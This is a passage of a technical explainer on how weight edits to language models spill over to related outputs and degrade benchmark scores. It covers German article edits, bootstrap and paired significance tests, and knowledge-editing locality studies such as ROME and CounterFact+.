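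The edits to "des" are less clear. GermanBERT's edit between the feminine and neuter genitive raised "des" by 3.70 points in the trained cell. It also raised it by 0.25 in the masculine nominative and 0.08 in the feminine dative, which were both untrained. Wrong labels alone would produce shifts of roughly 0.16 and 0.17 points in those two cells. These estimates are very uncertain because so few sentences were checked, but they are close enough to the measured values that neither shift is convincing evidence of spillover.

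Measuring transitive spillover between the masculine and neuter genitive is difficult for a similar reason, because each cell contains many sentences that belong in the other. If an edit changed true masculine genitives by 10 points and true neuter ones not at all, the measured changes, given the error rates in the sample, would be about 6.5 points for the masculine cell and 1.5 for the neuter.

One author checked the labels alone, so there is no measure of how often two annotators would agree. A larger sample with a second annotator would give better estimates of the error rates. Repeating the measurements on a few hundred sentences per cell, with labels that both annotators had confirmed, might be enough for the main result.

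### Tests with invented nouns

A model cannot have memorised which article goes with a noun it has never seen, so invented nouns test more directly whether it uses a rule. Drechsel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even strong language models handled the grammar of invented words unevenly, but they took their own test sentences for the twelve cells from ordinary Wikipedia text.

The researcher first gives the gender of an invented noun, "Flump", in a short sentence, "Der Flump schläft", and then asks for the article in another case, in "Ich sehe [MASK] Flump". The correct answer is "den". Copying the article from the first sentence would give "der", so the model must combine the gender with the new case to answer correctly. In the feminine version, "Die Flump schläft. Ich helfe [MASK] Flump", the correct answer is "der". The invented nouns should not have endings that reveal their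 gender, such as "-ung", which is almost always feminine.

The researcher would run this test on the original model, apply the nominative edit, and then measure "die" in the feminine dative with invented and real nouns. If the original model fails with invented nouns but succeeds with rare real ones, it probably relies on stored information about each noun. If it succeeds with invented nouns and the edit spills over to them as much as to real ones, stored noun and article combinations cannot explain the spillover. The model would then seem to follow a rule but produce "der" with shared weights. If the edit spills over only to real nouns, that would suggest that the model uses stored associations for familiar nouns and a rule for new ones.

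A related test would keep some real nouns out of the edit's training data. The German study splits its data by sentence, so the same noun can appear in both training and testing. Drechsel and Herbold used a stricter split for a GRADIEND model of sentiment, training it on one set of positive and negative words and testing it on others. The encoder still separated the new words, though less clearly than the training words. In a German version of this test, weaker effects on new nouns would suggest that the edit was partly specific to the nouns used in training.

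Varying sentence structure could provide further evidence. Webelhuth's *Do German-trained LLMs track grammatical relationships?* describes tests of whether models use grammatical structure or shortcuts between nearby words. The tests include dative case and vary the distance between words separately from how deeply they are embedded in the sentence. A researcher could similarly lengthen "Ich helfe [MASK] Frau" to "Ich helfe [MASK] seit langem kranken Frau" (I help the woman who has long been ill). After a definite article in the dative, the adjective ending "-en" is the same for all three genders, so it does not reveal the noun's gender. A model that uses the rule should still predict "der", while one that relies on the word next to the gap should do worse. Repeating the comparison after the edit would show whether spillover is stronger in sentences where the model relies on nearby words.

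## Testing for general loss with benchmarks and confidence intervals

The neutral set tests whether an edited model can still fill in hidden words in one kind of German sentence, while a benchmark scores the model on many separate tasks. Drechsel and colleagues ran the SuperGLEBer benchmark on four of their six models and describe the scores as mostly unchanged. That is accurate for GBERT and GermanGPT-2, but GermanBERT's score fell after every edit and EuroBERT's fell after several. Telling whether the edits caused these losses requires knowing how much the scores vary for other reasons.

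### What GLUE and SuperGLEBer measure

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a widely used English benchmark for models like BERT. It combines nine tasks into a single number, as *SuperGLUE* (2019) explains. The tasks fall into three groups in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023):

- single sentences, such as CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical English
- similarity and paraphrase, such as QQP, which compares pairs of questions from the website Quora
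- inference, such as RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another

SuperGLUE is a harder successor with eight tasks. It keeps the two hardest tasks from GLUE and adds new formats, including question answering.

SuperGLEBer is a German benchmark that Jan Pfister and Andreas Hotho introduced in 2024. According to *SuperGLEBer*, a project page from the German supercomputing association NHR-Verein, the benchmark's 29 tasks include document classification, sentence similarity, question answering and sequence tagging. In sequence tagging, the model labels each word, for example as part of a person's or place's name.

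These tasks don't involve choosing an article, so a model that had started to put "die" before masculine nouns could still sort documents as well as before. SuperGLEBer is therefore better suited to detecting broad degradation than spillover.

### Fine-tuning before scoring

A masked model has only learned to fill in words, so it can't do most of these tasks without further training. Researchers normally replace its prediction head with a small new output layer, fine-tune the model on labelled examples of the task, and score it on examples it has not seen. A benchmark with 29 tasks therefore tests 29 different fine-tuned versions of the edited model.

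In the debiasing study, Drechsel and Herbold fine-tuned each masked model and GPT-2 on all the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, with three passes through the training data. They tested the two LLaMA models on the tasks without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning changes the weights again, so it can repair some of the damage from an edit. A benchmark score taken after fine-tuning therefore measures how good a starting point the edited weights are for further training, rather than exactly how well the edited model works as it is. Drechsel and Herbold found that debiasing generally lowered language modelling scores, while performance after fine-tuning often remained stable. Even if the benchmark score is unchanged, the edit may have damaged the model's original ability to predict words.

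### How the bootstrap produces an interval

SuperGLEBer scores in the German study come with a margin of ±0.4 points. To calculate it, Drechsel and colleagues used a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples, which works roughly as follows:

1. From each task's test examples, draw a new test set of the same size at random, allowing examples to repeat.
2. Calculate the benchmark score on the new test sets, using the predictions that the model has already made.
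3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the scores.
4. Discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The remaining scores span the 95% interval.

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of test examples. The table gives the range of margins that Drechsel and Herbold obtained for some of the GLUE tasks, across all the models in their study:

| Task | Examples | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
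| QQP | 40,430 | 0.2–0.5 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.5–1.4 |
| RTE | 277 | 3.2–6.3 |
| WNLI | 71 | 4.5–11.9 |
| GLUE overall | 69,711 | 1.0–2.0 |

GLUE gives each task the same weight, so the 71 examples in WNLI count as much as the 40,430 in QQP. A margin of 10 points on WNLI would by itself give the overall score a margin of about 1.1 points. If every example counted equally, nearly 70,000 examples would give a margin of only about 0.3 points at 70% accuracy.

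### Noise that the interval leaves out

The bootstrap resamples the test examples but keeps the model's predictions fixed, so the confidence interval does not include variation from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed would produce different predictions, because the seed determines the initial values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

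Drechsel and Herbold reduced seed noise by averaging over three seeds, and they applied each bootstrap resample to all three runs. The confidence interval still does not account for the seed noise that remains in the average. Drechsel and colleagues used the same bootstrap approach in the German study but do not state how many seeds they used.

Seed noise can be as large as the losses being measured. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed raised the average score on seven English tasks by 0.37, 0.46 and 0.58 points for three related models. One of these models scored 0.06 points below its parent with the first seed and 0.03 above it with the second. All three scores rose, so comparing models fine-tuned with the same seed might cancel some of the noise, but two seeds are too few to be sure. SuperGLEBer has about four times as many tasks, so its average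 should vary less, perhaps about half as much if its tasks are similarly noisy.

The effect of the random seed on accuracy differs greatly between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that give standard deviations of about 0.3 points for QQP and 0.5 for the question-answering task BoolQ. The figures are about 3.5 points for MultiRC, which asks questions about paragraphs, and 4.3 for SuperGLUE's version of RTE. MultiRC has thousands of test examples, so its bootstrap interval is fairly narrow even though its accuracy depends heavily on the seed.

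The score also depends on which of the three GRADIEND runs the researchers kept, since another run could have produced a more or less damaging edit.

### The German scores

The table gives the SuperGLEBer scores before and after the seven edits to each model. Every score has a margin of ±0.4.

| Model | Original | After the seven edits, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GBERT | 76.7 | 76.6, 76.6, 76.6, 76.6, 76.7, 76.7, 76.8 |
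| GermanGPT-2 | 45.4 | 45.3 for all seven |
| GermanBERT | 70.7 | 70.1, 70.1, 70.1, 70.2, 70.2, 70.2, 70.2 |
| EuroBERT | 68.3 | 67.0, 67.0, 67.4, 67.5, 68.1, 68.4, 68.4 |

Among the edited models, GBERT most clearly kept its general ability. One edit raised the probability of "die" by 4.20 points in the trained cell, but no benchmark score after any of its edits differs from the original model's by more than 0.1.

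ModernGBERT and LLaMA have no scores because Drechsel and colleagues limited the benchmark to models with fewer than a billion weights to save computing time. ModernGBERT's scores would have been the most useful, because it had by far the largest shifts on neutral text.

Some of the entity-recognition results are also unusable. For certain combinations of model and task, the software found no entities, so the score was zero both before and after the edit. Drechsel and colleagues attribute this to incompatible software. A score that starts at zero can't fall, so including these tasks makes the average loss look smaller. If the overall score is a simple average and 4 of the 29 tasks are stuck at zero, a fall of 0.6 points overall would mean an average fall of about 0.7 points on the other 25.

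### Overlapping intervals can hide a loss

GermanBERT's score has an interval from 70.3 to 71.1 before the nominative edit and from 69.7 to 70.5 after it. The difference could still be significant even though these intervals overlap, because the uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins.

The margin of a 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of 0.4 corresponds to a standard error of 0.204. If the errors of the two scores are independent, their squares add up:

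standard error of the difference = √(0.204² + 0.204²) = 0.289

z = 0.6 / 0.289 ≈ 2.1

Here z is the difference measured in standard errors, and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The fall from 70.7 to 70.1 is barely significant, with a p-value of about 0.04, although the intervals overlap. The fall to 70.2 gives a z of 1.7 and is not significant. Both results are sensitive to rounding, since the exact drop behind "70.7 to 70.1" could be between 0.5 and 0.7 points.

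For two scores with equal margins, the intervals separate only when the difference exceeds twice the margin, which is 0.8 points in this example. A difference of that size gives a z of about 2.8 and a p of about 0.006, so requiring separate intervals is far stricter than an ordinary 5% test. Drechsel and Herbold used this standard to decide whether debiasing had significantly improved a model. It is cautious for claims of improvement, but in a search for damage it makes real losses easier to miss.

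The calculation also assumes that the two scores are independent, which is wrong when both models answer the same questions. If a resample contains many hard questions, both scores fall together and their difference changes little. If the scores have a correlation of r, the standard error of their difference is 0.204 × √(2 × (1 − r)). At r = 0.5, the z for GermanBERT's largest drop would be 2.9, and at r = 0.8 it would be 4.6.

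Drechsel and colleagues could calculate this difference directly without rerunning any model. In each of the 1,000 resamples, they would score both models on the same examples and record the difference in scores. The middle 95% of those differences would be the confidence interval.

### Seven edits with nearly the same loss

Even a highly significant difference would not establish that the edits damaged GermanBERT. If they had, the stronger edits should generally have caused more damage. The seven edits' effects on the target word range from 0.01 to 3.70 percentage points, but all seven edited models score either 70.1 or 70.2.

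Only the original model's score stands apart. If separate evaluations varied by several tenths of a point, the seven edited models would be unlikely to score so close together. The gap may come from something that all the edited models share and the original lacks. The original might have had a different seed or software version. Saving and reloading an edited model could also have changed something, such as a layer that the benchmark uses but word prediction does not.

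Two further checks could show whether the edits caused the lower score. The first is to evaluate the original model about five times with different seeds. If the scores average 70.2, the reported 70.7 was a lucky run and there was no loss. If they stay close to 70.7, the second check is to make a copy of the model with alpha set to zero and take it through the same steps as the edited models. This copy has the same weights as the original, so a score of 70.2 would mean that those steps caused the loss. If the copy also scores 70.7, the edits are responsible.

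### EuroBERT's larger losses

EuroBERT's original interval runs from 67.9 to 68.7. The intervals for three edited models lie entirely below it, and a fourth meets it only at 67.9. Under the independence assumption, these four losses have z-values between 2.8 and 4.5, so the choice of test examples does not plausibly explain them.

The losses do not follow the strength of the edits either:

| Cells in the edit | Change of article | SuperGLEBer | Shift in the trained cell, in points | Significant shift on neutral text |
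|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine nominative | "der" to "die" | 68.4 | 7.36 | No |
| Masculine nominative and dative | "der" to "dem" | 68.4 | 0.16 | No |
| Feminine and neuter genitive | "der" to "des" | 68.1 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Feminine accusative and genitive | "der" to "die" | 67.5 | 0.12 | No |
| Feminine and neuter dative | "der" to "dem" | 67.4 | 1.28 | Yes |
| Feminine accusative and dative | "der" to "die" | 67.0 | 0.45 | No |
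| Masculine nominative and genitive | "der" to "des" | 67.0 | 0.60 | Yes |

The edit with by far the strongest effect on its target scored slightly higher than the original model. The two edits with the lowest scores had modest effects on their targets, and only one of them significantly changed the target word on neutral text. All three significant shifts on neutral text round to 0.00 percentage points. A test on neutral text would therefore not have been useful for predicting the losses.

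All seven edits had also passed the 99% rule. If Drechsel and colleagues had applied the same rule to SuperGLEBer, the lowest acceptable score would have been 67.6, and four of the seven edits would have failed. Either the edits damaged abilities that the neutral set doesn't test, or noise in the benchmark lowered their scores.

If the overall score is a simple average of 29 tasks, a single bad fine-tuning run could explain a fall of 1.3 points, since losing 38 points on one task would lower the average by that much even if the other scores stayed the same. Fine-tuning occasionally fails in this way, leaving a model that gives nearly every example the same label. The individual task scores would show whether this happened. Small losses on most tasks would suggest real degradation, but if one task had collapsed, it would be worth running it again with a new seed.

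### A paired test of right and wrong answers

A more sensitive method compares two models question by question. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method to check whether models lose accuracy when engineers make them cheaper to run. It needs only a record of which questions the model answered correctly before and after a change, so it also works for weight edits.

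Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 70% right. After an edit, it gets 150 of those answers wrong but gives correct answers to 100 questions that it previously got wrong:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 6,850 | 150 |
| Wrong before the edit | 100 | 2,900 |

Accuracy has fallen from 70% to 69.5%. Only the 250 flips, the questions on which the two models' results differ, provide evidence about which model is better. The models do equally well on the 9,750 questions in the other two boxes.

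If the edit had no effect on accuracy, a flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks how surprising the split is under that assumption. With b losses and c gains,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 50 / √250 ≈ 3.2

Kübler and colleagues calculate the exact probability of at least b losses in b + c coin tosses, which is about 0.001 in this example. Their test is one-sided, so it is more sensitive to damage than a two-sided test but cannot detect an improvement.

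At 70% accuracy, each of the two accuracies has a standard error of 0.46 points. Treating them as independent gives their difference a standard error of 0.65 points, so the z for a fall of 0.5 points is only about 0.8. This is almost no evidence of a loss, whereas the same data are strong evidence when the analysis uses the pairing.

The z-score depends on the number of flips as well as the fall in accuracy. If the edit had caused 1,050 losses and 1,000 gains, accuracy would also have fallen by 0.5 points, but z would be only 1.1. So no fixed number of questions is enough to detect a loss of a given size.

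### Combining many tasks

A benchmark needs one verdict from many tasks. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach it:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all tasks and treats them as one large test.
- The largest-drop test calculates z for each task and takes the highest. It then simulates coin tosses for all the tasks many times, and counts how often chance alone produces a highest z at least as large.
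- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each task and adds up their logarithms. Multiplied by −2, the sum follows a known distribution if no task has become worse.

Which test works best depends on how the damage is spread. Consider two imaginary edits, each tested on three tasks. The first edit damages one task, with 70 losses and 40 gains, while the others have 200 of each and 150 of each. The second causes 215 losses and 185 gains on every task. The three tests give roughly these p-values:

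| Damage | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one task | 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Equal on all three tasks | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The pooled test misses the damage to one task because the flips from the other two obscure it. The largest-drop test misses the damage spread evenly across tasks because no single task stands out. Fisher's method does reasonably well in both cases, and Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in larger simulations.

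They suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below the threshold. With a 5% threshold, this rule could in theory raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the rate in their simulations was usually lower.

The pooled test also gives every question the same weight, whereas GLUE gives every task the same weight. A large loss on a small task can therefore lower the GLUE score noticeably but barely affect the pooled test. Researchers who report the benchmark average should use a test that weights tasks equally, such as a paired bootstrap of that average.

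### Small losses and harmless flips

Kübler and colleagues tried their tests on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model with eight billion weights, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Some versions store numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors.

| Change | Losses | Gains | Questions that flipped | Fall in accuracy, in points | p (pooled) |
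|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit version of the model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 0.000001 |

The paired test gives strong evidence that the fall of 0.79 points is real, which is harder to see from the accuracy scores alone because one of the six benchmarks improved slightly. In a larger model with 70 billion weights, the same change to attention caused a fall of only 0.29 points. The pooled test still detected this fall (p = 0.025), but the result is less certain because Fisher's method gave p = 0.076.

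The first row shows that answers can flip even if the model has not changed. Kübler and colleagues also ran the model with different software, on a different type of chip and on one chip instead of eight. In theory, none of these changes should affect the answers, but between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped. This happened because computers round as they add, so adding a long list of numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The tests did not flag any of these runs.

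The two 8-bit versions had almost the same share of flips, but only one became less accurate, so flips alone do not measure damage. Other researchers had suggested treating a flip rate of 5% or more as a warning sign, which would have flagged both versions.

The largest-drop test can detect a loss that the pooled test misses. For one version with 8-bit weights, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that version had 17 losses and only 4 gains, and the largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014.

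Testing many edits this way takes a lot of computing time. To save time, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on a set of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 with the same result every time. The remaining questions still contained 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the 8-bit attention caused. This shortcut is riskier for weight edits because a targeted edit could break exactly those answers that random noise never changes, so a researcher should first check the full set for at least a few edits.

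### Paired tests after fine-tuning

The Llama models in these experiments answered the questions directly, but a masked model needs fine-tuning first. A paired test therefore compares two particular fine-tuned models, which may differ because of the edit or because fine-tuning went better for one of them.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports that two runs of the same model with different seeds disagreed on about 24% of MultiRC examples. With the 4,848 examples in the debiasing study's version of the task, a paired test would put the standard error of the difference between the runs' scores at about 0.7 points. But the variation between seeds implies that two such runs typically differ by several points, so the test would often report a highly significant loss between two runs of the same unedited model.

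A better design is to fine-tune the original and the edited model with the same five seeds and calculate the difference in score for each seed. Suppose the edited model scores lower by 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 points. The mean loss is 0.6, and the differences vary so little that p is about 0.001. If the differences are instead −1.6, +0.3, −0.9, +0.4 and −1.2, the mean loss is still 0.6, but p is about 0.2. More seeds would help in the second case, but more test questions would do little.

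Some tasks are scored on a scale rather than as right or wrong, such as rating sentence similarity. Kübler and colleagues compare two models on these tasks with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the models' scores within each question. If a model answered the same question several times, they first average its scores for that question. Counting each attempt as a separate question would make the p-value far too small, because repeating a question provides no information about other questions.

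### Gender and race edits by the same method

GRADIEND edits can do much more damage than the German ones did. In the debiasing study, Drechsel and Herbold measured how scores changed on GLUE, SuperGLUE and StereoSet. The last of these needs no fine-tuning. It includes sentences such as "Girls tend to be more [MASK] than boys" and offers three words for the gap: one that fits a stereotype ("soft"), one that goes against it ("determined") and one that makes no sense ("fish"). Its language modelling score is the share of sentences for which the model prefers a meaningful word. The table gives the average change in points across seven models:

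| Edit | GLUE | SuperGLUE | StereoSet language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female/Male | −0.00 | −0.63 | −0.73 |
| Black/White | −0.95 | +0.27 | −0.09 |
| Asian/White | −2.76 | −2.39 | −5.45 |
| Asian/Black | −2.79 | −3.40 | −8.14 |
| Christian/Jewish | −2.16 | +0.38 | −0.38 |

The gender edit did not change the average GLUE score, and the drop in its average SuperGLUE score could be noise. If each score has a margin of 1.8 points and the errors are independent, the average change over seven models has a margin of about 1 point. The two edits involving Asian terms lowered the average score by more than twice that margin on both benchmarks. The average change can be zero even if some models got worse and others improved.

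For both Asian edits, the StereoSet loss is about two to three times the GLUE loss, as expected if fine-tuning repaired some of the damage. The Christian/Jewish edit does not fit this explanation, since it lowered the GLUE score by 2.16 points and the StereoSet score by only 0.38. The two kinds of test seem to detect partly different problems, so neither can replace the other.

Drechsel and Herbold attribute the weaker results for race and religion partly to noisier training data. They removed names with other meanings and sentences with other clues to gender from the gender data, but for race and religion they did not separate the colour white from the racial term, or the name Christian from the religion. An edit trained on this data also changes how the model handles colours and names.

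The method for choosing the edit strength may have added to the damage. The selection score is the product of the neutral score, the balance between the two groups, and the total probability that the model gives to words for either group. In the gender test, BERT already gave about 95% of its probability to male and female names, so an edit could hardly raise that total. For the Asian/White edit, the average probability of each group's terms was no more than about 0.1%. An edit that doubled such a small probability would double the selection score, so it could be chosen even if it lowered the model's language modelling score by 40%.

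## What knowledge-editing studies find about related facts

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained language model, such as the team a footballer plays for, without retraining the whole model. Most research on the side effects of weight edits comes from this field, partly because the consequences of a changed fact are easier to list than those of a changed article. Researchers usually apply three tests to an edit:

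- Reliability: the model gives the new answer to the prompt that the edit used.
- Generality: the model also gives the new answer to rewordings of that prompt.
- Locality, or specificity: the model's answers to other prompts stay the same.

In the German study, Drechsel and colleagues merged the first two by measuring the trained cell on sentences held back from training. The ten untrained cells test locality for related items, and the neutral text tests it for everything else. Early fact editors often did not separate these two parts of locality.

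### Editing facts in BERT

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a second neural network, KnowledgeEditor, to predict the weight change for a requested edit. Its input includes the request and the gradient for the new answer. Its training minimises the loss on the new answer under a constraint on all other outputs:

sum over other inputs of KL(outputs before, outputs after) ≤ m

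Hakimi and colleagues later used KL divergence to compare whole distributions. De Cao and colleagues started with a loose margin m and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of the validation edits, until m reached a small final value.

The BERT model in this experiment did not fill in words. De Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned it to label claims as true or false, and each edit reversed one label. The table gives the results in percent:

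| Method | Edit succeeds | Other labels kept | Rewordings follow the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the first layer | 100 | 99.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100 | 87.0 | 95.6 |
| Predicted edit, limit on the size of the weight change | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.0 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 |
| KnowledgeEditor, also trained on rewordings | 98.5 | 98.6 | 95.3 |

The third row is for the same kind of editor, but constrained to keep the weight change small instead of keeping the outputs stable. This editor preserved only 45.1% of the other labels, fewer than random guessing would match, so a small weight change does not guarantee small side effects. The two fine-tuning rows show the usual trade-off, where the more local edit often fails on rewordings.

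The other claims came from the general validation data, so most of them were probably unrelated to the edited claim. Keeping 98% of their labels is therefore better evidence that the edit preserved predictions on unrelated text than that it did not spill over to related facts. A true-or-false label also does not show changes in probability that stay on the same side of 50%. De Cao and colleagues plotted the models' scores and found many such changes after fine-tuning all layers, but few after KnowledgeEditor's edits. Most of the labels that KnowledgeEditor wrongly reversed were ones where BERT's original probability was close to 50%.

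### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) edited BERT, a masked language model, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]". They looked for the neurons that contribute most to a correct answer. To score each neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the gradients of the answer's probability. They kept the neurons that scored highly for most rewordings of the same fact, which left about four of BERT's 36,864 candidate neurons per fact.

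Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. If the neurons cause the answers, editing one capital should affect other capitals more than birthplaces.

Dai and colleagues changed a fact by editing the vector that each of its neurons adds to the model's internal state. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. To limit spillover, they left out neurons shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. They tried this on ten facts from each relation, and the new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases.

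The same change to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded, but it still raised perplexity by 10.1 on other facts with the same relation and by 4.3 on facts with different relations. Because the random edits add the same numbers as the real ones, this suggests that some of the side effects come from the size of the edit alone.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output weights of 20 neurons to zero. The table gives perplexity before and after:

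| Erased relation | Erased facts | All other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

They describe the effect on other relations as moderate, but all four edits would have exceeded the German study's 1% limit on perplexity. The average over all other relations can also hide spillover. If 33 other relations count equally, a 1.1% rise could mean that perplexity rose by 43% for one of them, perhaps place of death, and stayed the same for the rest.

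Some of the target effects are also less impressive than they look, because BERT assigned very little probability to the correct birthplaces even before the edit. Its perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.07% for the correct answer.

### Singular and plural determiners

The closest precedent for the article edits is a study of English determiners in BERT. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for knowledge neurons using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be ungrammatical. They found one neuron for the plural "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that".

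They then set one neuron's activation to zero and measured the probabilities of other words before the noun. This leaves the weights unchanged, but setting the neuron's output weights to zero, as Dai and colleagues did, would have the same effect.

Switching off the plural neuron made all the plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to find the neuron. Most singular words became more likely. A general representation of number would produce these changes, but words that do not mark number also shifted. "Scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", became less likely, and "any", "all" and "unified" shifted by a smaller amount. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, rather than a rule of grammar.

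The German results are a similar mixture, but the effect spreads differently. In English it reaches many different words that tend to go with plural nouns, while in German it reaches one word, "der", in contexts with a different gender and case.

The two studies also measure the shift differently. Niu and colleagues divide the change in probability by the smaller of the two probabilities, so a doubling counts as +1 and a halving as −1, whatever the word's initial probability. Their measure is better for detecting spillover to rare words, while delta P is better for judging whether the spillover matters in practice.

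The edit had little effect on which determiner BERT preferred. On the main set of sentences, BERT preferred the correct one in 100% of cases before the edit and 94.8% after it. On three similar sets, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. The method is also unreliable for facts. Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86% for two other models, T5-XL and GPT-J. They conclude that the neurons influence the prediction but that the rest of the model largely determines it.

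A weak edit can pass a locality test because it changes so little overall. A fairer measure would divide the shift on related items by the shift on the target. By that measure, some of the smallest German edits, such as LLaMA's nominative edit, spill over a great deal to related items.

Niu and colleagues also used ROME, the fact editor described earlier, to make GPT-2 XL write "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The edit affected sentences about the authors but not sentences about "the pilots". These are only a few examples, but they suggest that how far a grammatical edit spreads depends partly on its training data. ROME edits one subject at a time, while each GRADIEND direction comes from thousands of sentences with many different nouns. This difference would explain why the German edits reach new nouns, but not why they spread to untrained cells.

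### Neighbour prompts with and without the edited subject

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the ROME editing method and CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. CounterFact tests locality, meaning whether an edit leaves other facts alone, on neighbours, which are other subjects with the same relation and the same original answer. For an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one neighbour prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

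Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, suspected that this test was too easy because its prompts never mention the edited subject. In one of their examples, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt mentioned the Louvre. They therefore built CounterFact+, which puts the edited fact before each neighbour prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

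The table shows the percentage of prompts each model passed. FT-L fine-tunes one layer and limits how far each weight can move.

| Model | Method | Plain neighbour prompts | Edited fact in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No edit | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
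| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |

The unedited models also do worse on the longer prompts, probably because the word "English" has just appeared. The damage from an edit is therefore the drop from the unedited model's score on the same prompts. ROME lowers GPT-J's score by 4 points on the plain prompts and 30 on the longer ones. MEMIT is the most local method on the plain prompts, but FT-L is the most local on the longer ones.

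The sentence that CounterFact+ adds contains both the edited subject and the new answer, so its results don't separate their effects. A version that mentioned only the subject, such as "Danielle Darrieux was an actress", would show how much leakage the name alone can trigger.

Like the original CounterFact, the German test omits cases where the trained context appears in the same prompt as the related item. Drechsel and colleagues excluded sentences such as "Der Hund gehört der Frau" (the dog belongs to the woman), in which the first "der" is masculine nominative and the second is feminine dative. An edit that changes "der" to "die" in the nominative could affect the second article more strongly when the trained context is in the same sentence.

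Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also object that CounterFact compares only two words. After the Louvre edit, related words such as "Vatican" became more likely too, and comparing only "Paris" and "Rome" would not show this. They therefore measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models over the whole vocabulary. Adding the edited fact to the prompts multiplied the average divergence in GPT-J by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but only 1.6 for FT-L.

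The ratios are informative, but the absolute values need correcting. With the reported divergence of 0.000018 for ROME on the longer prompts, the gap between the two answers' probabilities could move by about 0.6 points at most, yet the same study reports that it moved by 23 points. The divergences were probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary rather than summed. Multiplying by 50,000 gives a more plausible value of about 0.9.

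### Facts that should change and facts that should not

Neighbour tests treat every change as an error. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, point out that many facts should change after an edit, because they follow from it. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria. The table applies them to an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince:

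| Criterion | Example | Answer should |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings | change |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | change |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | change |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name) | change |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson as a sibling of Prince | stay |
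| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | stay |

Half of the dataset's 4,000 edits are facts that had recently been added to the database Wikidata, and half are invented changes. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, so failures cannot come from an edit that did not take hold. They also scored only questions that the model could handle before the edit.

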